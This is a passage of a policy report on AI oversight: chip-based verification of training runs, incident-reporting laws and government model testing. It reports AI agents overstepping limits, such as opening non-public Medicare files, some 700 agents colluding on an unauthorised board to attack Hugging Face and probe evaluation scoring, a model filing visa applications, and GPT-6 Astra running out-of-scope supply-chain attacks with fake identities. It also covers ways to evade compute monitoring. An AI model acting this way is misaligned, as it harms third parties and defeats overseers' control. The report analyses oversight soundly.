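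Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymous usage reports. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy. This protects the customer's privacy, but the auditor cannot distinguish a chip training a secret model from one running a model for the public. Inspectors could then visit to check the chips against the reports.

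### Shavit's design for verifying a run

Usage records can show that 29,000 chips ran for 100 days, but not what they computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a system that would let an inspector check this as well, without seeing the developer's data or model. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short code that in practice only the same data can produce.
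2. For every run, the developer keeps a transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns what, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced those weights. It does so on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
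5. The cluster repeats short pieces of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, processes the same data and tests whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. An exact match is not possible, because tiny hardware differences accumulate.
6. If the transcript holds up, the cluster checks it against the rules, for example on total computation, the type of data or the model's score on a test.

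The weights have to be recorded at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand. Inspectors have to visit because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, though this usually leaves damage that an inspector can find.

An inspector needs to examine surprisingly few chips. Each inspection fails to find evidence if the chip was not part of the run or happened to record nothing, so:

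chance of missing the run = (1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip recorded its weights)^(chips inspected)

Suppose a company owns a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a training run. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in a month. An inspector who examines 83 chips that month then has a 90% chance of finding one with traces of the run. Those traces prove a violation only once the run has passed the legal limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch a run earlier, an inspector can set a threshold below twice the limit and inspect more chips.

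Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that if the world had ten million H100s, inspectors would need about 6,000 chip inspections a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and about 77,000 to catch one of 10^25 FLOP. If those ten million chips were three times as fast as an H100, catching the smaller run would take 232,000 inspections. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world may already have about this much computing power, which equals 30 million H100s. Epoch's 96 sites use 15.1 gigawatts, enough for 15 million H100-equivalents at roughly one kilowatt each, and they make up perhaps half of the world's total.

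The running costs come from pausing chips while they copy their weights, storing checkpoints that may take up terabytes each, and repeating training. Shavit gives no total, but he observes that developers would accept an extra 1% far more readily than an extra 20%. For a run that costs $125 million in chip rental, 1% would add $1.25 million and 20% would add $25 million.

If all the steps worked, the inspector could conclude that no run on the monitored chips had broken the rules in the past few months. The transcript check is the step most in doubt. Shavit based it on "proof of learning", a method by which a developer shows that it trained a model itself, and researchers had already found ways to fool that method. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the run's real history and may be willing to spend more on a false one than on the run itself. He left a secure solution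 to future work.

One of his partial remedies was for developers to commit to their data and settings before a run begins, so that they could not invent a matching history afterwards. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on far more than they did in 2023, because much of the training material does not exist before the run.

### Later work on verification and location

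*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining six safeguards, because any single one is weak and a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Some are security features inside the chips, some are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the rest depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. With a separate device, a government does not need to trust the chipmaker's own design. But much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to break it.

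Barnett considers what governments could do if they did not trust the monitoring. They could insist on full access to everything the chips run, but few companies or armies would accept that. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also end all the useful work the chips do. Much of the value of better verification is that it would let governments avoid both options.

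Distinguishing training from ordinary use, known as workload classification, would allow lighter monitoring. In pre-training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas a model serving the public runs on small groups of chips that work independently, with a load that varies with demand. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a model or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so he accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. Reinforcement learning has since made classification harder, because while a model generates its many attempts at a task, the chips behave much as they do when it answers customers. A company trying to hide a run would have a strong incentive to make the two look even more alike.

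Some research from 2025 aims to verify that chips are running only approved models. Barnett cites it as a possible safeguard if a dangerous model already exists. Even small clusters would then need monitoring, since they can run the finished model.

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips that were advanced enough, so governments could count the output there, record each transfer and keep a directory of owners. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for them. Barnett agrees that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, particularly smuggled ones, which leave no formal records.

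A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The test fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported advanced chips.

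Export licences would be a simpler source of information, because the government learns from each application where chips are going. The Commerce Department drafted a rule to require approval for exports of advanced AI chips to any country, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

### Runs that monitoring would miss

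A developer may spread one run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. This is inefficient today because the chips have to exchange so much data, but Barnett regards better methods of distributed training as one of the main threats to compute thresholds. He says governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. Lowering that size would subject many more owners to monitoring, and a skilled developer could disguise the transfers.

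Chips outside the reporting countries leave another gap in monitoring. A US rule can bind American companies and their foreign branches, and inspectors can visit only where a government lets them in. Some states may refuse all inspections, and others may keep chips on military sites closed to rivals. Satellite images can show a large building in such a country but not whether its owner is obeying an agreement.

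Closer monitoring also affects customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. A cloud company's records can show when a business is about to launch a product or how fast it is growing. Several of the largest providers develop models themselves, so they compete with the customers whose usage they would examine. Limiting reports to very large jobs would spare nearly all other customers. The department argued that European and Californian privacy laws either did not protect the information it wanted under the 2024 proposal or allowed exceptions.

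### What is possible with existing hardware

Governments could immediately buy satellite images, collect permits in one place, require owners to register large clusters, and require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers and record their chip-hours. None of these measures requires new chip technology. Together, these records would let a regulator notice that a company with 500,000 chips had reported no training for a year, and ask why. The obstacle is a lack of legal authority. The US government began to use such authority in 2024 and then gave it up.

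Location checks are an intermediate case. Chips that can already sign messages with a built-in key may need only new software and a network of trusted servers, while older chips may never support the checks. Shavit's system is much further from being ready. It needs chips that run only approved built-in software, packaging that shows tampering, clusters that both sides trust and a check on transcripts that nobody can fool. Some of the components exist. Nvidia once used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, and several large chip designers have agreed to adopt a shared, open design for the part of a chip that verifies its software. Companies could prepare by publishing hashes of their transcripts and letting inspectors practise in their data centres.

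New chip features would spread fairly quickly if chipmakers adopted them. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing about fourfold a year, the chips in use today will make up only about 6% of the total in two years. But a secret run needs only enough unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. The sites Epoch covers hold the equivalent of 15 million H100s, enough for about 500 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and most of those chips will still work in two years. To prove that no such run was taking place, a government would have to find and inspect the old chips as well as the new ones.

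## Reporting incidents to governments

Chip records can show that a large training run is taking place, but not that a model has broken into someone else's computer. Governments learn of such incidents from the developer, the victim or the press. A duty to report incidents is meant to ensure that the developer tells the government promptly. Lawmakers have to decide which incidents developers must report, what starts the reporting period and how long it lasts. They also have to decide who receives the report, who else may see it and what happens afterwards.

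### Which events count

California, New York and Illinois all use the term "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
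- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The New York State Assembly's bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same list.

Because of the requirement of death or injury, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of its most capable model unless somebody was hurt as a result. An autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $500 million would probably fall outside the definition too, because a risk counts as catastrophic only at $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause clearly covers events that harmed nobody, and the company has to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

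The California Legislature used slightly broader wording in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where theft of weights also counts if it leads to loss of property. The company's own duty to report does not include that wording.

New York's rule was initially much broader. The original act, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a "safety incident" as any of several kinds of event, including autonomous behaviour by a frontier model, that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

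The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on "serious incidents", the term used in the EU AI Act, addresses high-risk AI systems but not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Frontier developers therefore rely mainly on the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches as well as physical harm.

A US House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and would develop the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts.

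### The deadlines

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
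| Illinois SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved, or reasonable suspicion that it was | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office | In use; voluntary, but the duty to report serious incidents is in the AI Act |
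| AI Incident Reporting Act (US House) | Discovery of dangerous activity | 7 days; the Commerce Department then has 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases | Commerce Department | Introduced 25 June 2026; not law |

The US entries come from the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and from PYMNTS's account of the House bill. For the EU, the two shortest deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, and the longer ones from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The AI Act requires a report only "without undue delay", so developers that sign the Code have more certainty about when to report than those that don't.

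When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define discovery. Suppose an engineer sees strange traffic on 1 March, a security team traces it to a model on 10 March, and lawyers conclude on 25 March that it meets the legal definition of an incident. The report is due on 16 March if discovery means the first sign, 25 March if it means the technical finding, and 9 April if it means the legal conclusion.

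New York and Illinois give companies less room to delay. A company there must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until its investigation ends. New York's text also mentions 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, and joins the two starting points with "or". A company might argue that it can use the later date, though that would make the reasonable-belief wording pointless. The Illinois act avoids this problem by leaving out the determination.

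ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so every regime needs a way to correct them. The three states let a company amend its report but do not require it to. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

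### What happens to a report

In the state reports, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California's and New York's forms must also cover whether the event involved internal use of a model. None of the three laws requires the developer to give a cause, list the people or organisations affected, or describe how it will prevent a repeat in the first report. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), New York's office can ask for more by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident.

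Members of the public may report incidents too. The offices must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. A victim would have to explain why the event qualifies, which is difficult for an organisation that has found an intruder in its system but does not know the intruder was an AI model.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California officials can share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security when they do. New York's office has discretion to share reports with "other governmental entities", which may include foreign governments. The reporting provisions do not require any of the states to tell the victim of an incident.

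The public will see only anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. The first official count is therefore due next month at the earliest, although California's incident-reporting duty has applied for almost a year. Even then, the totals may reveal little, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed description of one incident could easily identify the developer.

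Penalties for failing to report are modest. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. Only large developers face this penalty, although every frontier developer must report. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* also describes it as a penalty for large developers. New York has created a body called DIGIT to carry out the RAISE Act, and large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers.

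Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act's duty to report incidents starts a year before its duty to publish a safety framework. Throughout 2027, Illinois officials may therefore receive reports from companies that have not yet had to tell the state how they respond to incidents, although the same companies will have published frameworks under California's law.

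### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on a prototype model still in training. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, told the Australian government on 10 September and faced questions about it on 6 October.

The government went 84 days without hearing from OpenAI. The company took between 44 and 74 of those days to discover the incident, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. More than half of the delay therefore came before the discovery. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after discovery, because the time to discovery depends on how closely a company monitors its own agents.

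The table shows what the reporting deadline would have been under each rule if the rule had been in force and had covered the model. It gives the deadlines for two cases, one in which OpenAI learned of the intrusion on August 1 and one in which it learned on August 31.

| Rule | Would the event have qualified? | Latest date, if learned on 1 August | Latest date, if learned on 31 August | Would 10 September have been in time? |
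|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US House) | Possibly, depending on the Commerce Department's thresholds | 8 August | 7 September | No |

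The state laws probably do not cover the event, because there is no sign that the intrusion injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. The deception clause could apply if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI, but only if the company also concluded that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that opens files on a statistics portal without permission has clearly exceeded its limits, but a company could reasonably say that this is far less serious than mass casualties.

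The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches is the best fit among the rules in use. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it could object that the victim was outside the EU and that the model was not yet for sale. The House bill's term "security breaches" could mean breaches of the developer's own systems, breaches that its models commit, or both.

California was the only US state with a reporting duty in force that summer, so OpenAI may not have broken any US reporting law by waiting until September. A shorter deadline would not have changed this, because neither California's 15-day period nor New York's much stricter 72-hour period starts unless the event qualifies.

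### Australia's review and planned law

The Australian government called the intrusion unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review across several agencies, which produced 18 recommendations. The government published them on 10 November 2026, accepted them and said work on them had begun, according to Piper Alderman.

The review recommends considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. This requirement would cover the Medicare intrusion directly, because reporting would depend on what the agent did, not on how much harm followed. The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

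On the same day, ministers announced that they would legislate binding standards for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce the standards with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, respond to updated rules, and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". The announcement did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

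Ministers also left open whether a company's own report could later be used against it. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use certain information that an organisation volunteers about a cyber incident. On 12 October, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence advised the Prime Minister to expand these protections to help frontier developers report early. The review made a similar recommendation.

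The choice matters more if Parliament also changes the criminal law. An engineer who finds that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network will be slower to report it if the report could be used to prosecute a colleague. But if the law protected everything in a report, a reckless company could gain immunity by confessing. Parliament could avoid this by protecting only the report itself, so that investigators could still use evidence they obtain elsewhere. It could also deny protection to a company that knew of the incident and missed the reporting deadline.

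### The Hugging Face attack

In the Medicare case, the developer at least told the government about the intrusion. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source and moved to contain them.

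The details came out on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

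No US federal rule required OpenAI to tell any agency about the number of agents, the message board or the apparent motive. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, so it could not have reported this earlier. Counting from that day, a report would have been due by 23 July under a 72-hour rule, 25 July under the Code's five-day limit, 27 July under the House bill's seven-day limit and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. The public reports appeared 37 days after the discovery.

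The case for counting this attack as a critical safety incident under California law is stronger than it is for the Medicare intrusion. By communicating through an unauthorised channel, hundreds of agents may have deceived their developer to get around its monitoring. The evaluation tested hacking ability, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. The company would still have to accept that the agents had deceived it and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it disagreed, the state might never learn that the question had come up.

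The victim's disclosure is also only a partial substitute for a report. Hugging Face could describe what happened to its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had written to one another. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider notices. The European Commission therefore expects providers of high-risk systems to track and document relevant information before anything goes wrong. A frontier developer that keeps full logs of its agents can reconstruct an attack weeks later, as OpenAI and METR did.

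### The planned US federal system

The White House now wants AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a reporting system for AI laboratories, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

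The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not accept late reports, weak remedies or attempts to avoid responsibility. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Unless Congress or an agency requires companies to report incidents, a company that does not report one will risk the administration's displeasure but face no defined penalty or fixed deadline. The White House accord that six developers signed in September is also voluntary.

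The federal task force treated the visa case as something the government should hear about. Submitting visa applications would not count as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois unless the model deceived Anthropic or someone was hurt. The task force's list of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks is also much wider than the states' definition, and perhaps too wide. Users constantly try to jailbreak public models, so if the government asked for a report of every success, it would receive many minor reports.

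The federal system could eventually replace some state reports. California and New York allow their offices to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent and intended to address catastrophic risk. A company that chooses this route and then fails to follow the federal document violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on companies that opt in.

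The deadlines would affect which states could accept a federal rule. The House bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so a New York official could hardly call it equivalent. New York also requires companies that use a federal substitute to send the state a copy of each report when they file it, whereas California could stop receiving reports directly.

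### Narrow and broad definitions

Bommasani and colleagues recommended in the California report that lawmakers start with a tightly defined set of harms. They warned that reporting systems in other fields had sometimes used criteria so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise". A narrow list also makes reports more consistent and easier to compare. SB 53 starts with a narrow list, as they recommended.

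They also recommended that agencies review the incoming reports often, look for unexpected risks and revise the reporting criteria, and they suggested that legislatures consider giving agencies the power to expand those criteria. The law does not fully reflect this. SB 53's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers are subject to the law, but not which incidents must be reported. New York's office can at least consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, which might allow it to ask for near misses without a new statute.

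Processing reports costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. That programme covers a wide range of critical industries. A frontier AI law covers only a few companies, but each may run an enormous number of agents. If five developers each ran 10 million agent tasks a day and one task in a million broke a rule, reporting every violation would produce about 18,000 reports a year. If one violation in a thousand affected somebody outside the company, requiring reports only for those violations would produce about 18 a year.

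The case for including harmless misbehaviour is that it often has the same cause as a disaster. An agent that gets past its limits may do no damage if it opens files on a statistics portal, but the same behaviour in a hospital's network could delay treatment. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are also rare, so a regulator that waits for them will have few cases to learn from, and will learn from each only after the harm is done.

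Reports from several companies can also reveal a pattern that no single company would recognise. In 2026, an OpenAI model posted on GitHub against its instructions, OpenAI agents entered an Australian portal and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model submitted visa applications. The companies could treat each incident as an isolated fault. An official with reports on all four could ask whether current training methods make agents likely to act outside the limits of their tasks.

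A broad duty is hard to enforce, though, because misbehaviour that harms nobody usually prompts no complaint. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low even with some mandatory systems, such as the one for reporting adverse reactions to vaccines. A deadline that starts on discovery adds to the problem, because a company that searches its logs carefully will have to report more events than a careless competitor, which can comply without reporting events it never discovered.

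Aviation encourages incident reporting partly by protecting the people who report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential accounts of safety problems, including mistakes that did not lead to an accident. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots and controllers send their reports to a body that does not license or fine them. US aviation also offers people who report limited immunity from enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues found that reporting works better with such incentives, or where companies and regulators share an interest in solving the problem.

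The comparison with AI is imperfect. A pilot's report usually concerns one flight, and air traffic controllers, other crews and recording equipment may provide separate evidence. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the only evidence may be in that company's logs. Pilots also gain personally from immunity, whereas an AI company may mainly fear embarrassment or losing a customer, which immunity would not prevent. The state laws already provide confidentiality, which would help with embarrassment, but they do not stop a report from being used against the company that filed it.

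A reporting system could combine both approaches. Developers would have to report quickly whenever a model acted outside its instructions and entered somebody else's system or had another real effect outside the company. All four cases from 2026 would probably meet that test, and a company could apply it without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Developers could report attempts that safeguards blocked in a regular statistical summary, and staff could send confidential accounts of near misses to a body with no power to punish. An evaluation institute such as CAISI might receive those accounts, since it has the technical expertise and does not enforce the law.

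## Government testing and independent audits

An incident report contains only the company's own account of what its model did. Outsiders can check a company's statements by testing the model or by auditing the company. In a test, evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record what it does. In an audit, an outside body examines whether the company follows the safety practices it describes and whether its safety claims are accurate.

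Suppose a developer claims that its model stays within the limits of its tasks and that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. A test can check the first claim but not the second, because a model's behaviour does not show who can access its weights. An auditor can check the second claim by comparing the access logs with the approvals, but the logs contain little information about how the model behaves on hard tasks.

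### The US order of June 2026

Section 3 of the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for testing models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
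2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

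The 30-day period ends when the company first releases the model to partners. If partners get the model a month before the public, officials could have it two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, 2026). The order also rules out any licensing requirement, so a worrying test result does not by itself delay a release.

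Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with broader AI safety in the background. The choice of agencies fits this description, since the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's lack of a role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

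The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that officials had arranged to discuss it with industry on 4 August. The text was still confidential on 10 September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or name the participants, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

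The clearest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive". He did not say whether the National Security Agency had designated the model a covered model or what the reviewers had found.

It is reasonable to keep the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to a list of the models reviewed and the dates of each review. The list would at least show which companies took part and how long officials had each model. Mondaq expects the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage to make participation less voluntary in practice than on paper, but outsiders cannot check this without a list.

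### Testing by CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office

CAISI has tested models by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026, it renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

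OpenAI confirmed that it had given the US government GPT-5.5 before launch, but officials did not name the models they had tested or say what had changed in the new agreements, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*.

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, but it has published more of its findings, sometimes including its own mistakes. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government also said the institute helps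 developers fix weaknesses before models are widely used.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access faces a fine.

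| Programme | Can the developer refuse? | Subject of the tests | Usual timing | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June 2026 order | Yes | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing, unless the government or the company chooses to speak |
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | Risks to national security, including cyber, biological and chemical threats | Before and after release | Selected results |
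| UK AISI's tests | Yes | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, misbehaviour | Before and after release | Selected results, often with the method |
| AI Office evaluations | No, without risking a fine | Compliance with the AI Act; systemic risks | Mostly once a model is on the EU market | No automatic publication |

Voluntary testing gives evaluators earlier access, but the developer can stop cooperating at any time, so an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model. The AI Office does not have this problem, but by the time it has grounds for an evaluation, people may have been using the model for months.

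### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, UK AISI published an unusually specific finding about the behavior of GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release in a simulated security exercise. The exercise named the systems the model was allowed to attack. It involved no live systems, and the classifiers that normally block hacking requests were turned off.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that the target will later install. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers of open-source software and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate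 security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Some of the attacks might have been due to an ambiguous scope, so the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

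OpenAI's own test suggested the opposite. The test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, measured how often a model goes beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to the system card (OpenAI).

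Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different situations. A model can learn to avoid one kind of violation and still commit another. But an official who had seen only OpenAI's figures could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved, which is a strong argument for tests the developer does not design.

The finding did not stop the release, and there is no public sign that it changed the terms. OpenAI knew about the attacks at launch and described them in its system card, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the launch announcement left them out. UK AISI published its own post on 28 September, weeks after the release began. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, so releasing the model with them on was not necessarily reckless. UK AISI thought that sandboxing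 (confining a model to a closed environment) and monitoring might also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

On 1 December, UK AISI published its next major result, a test of models' ability to attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in its research section.

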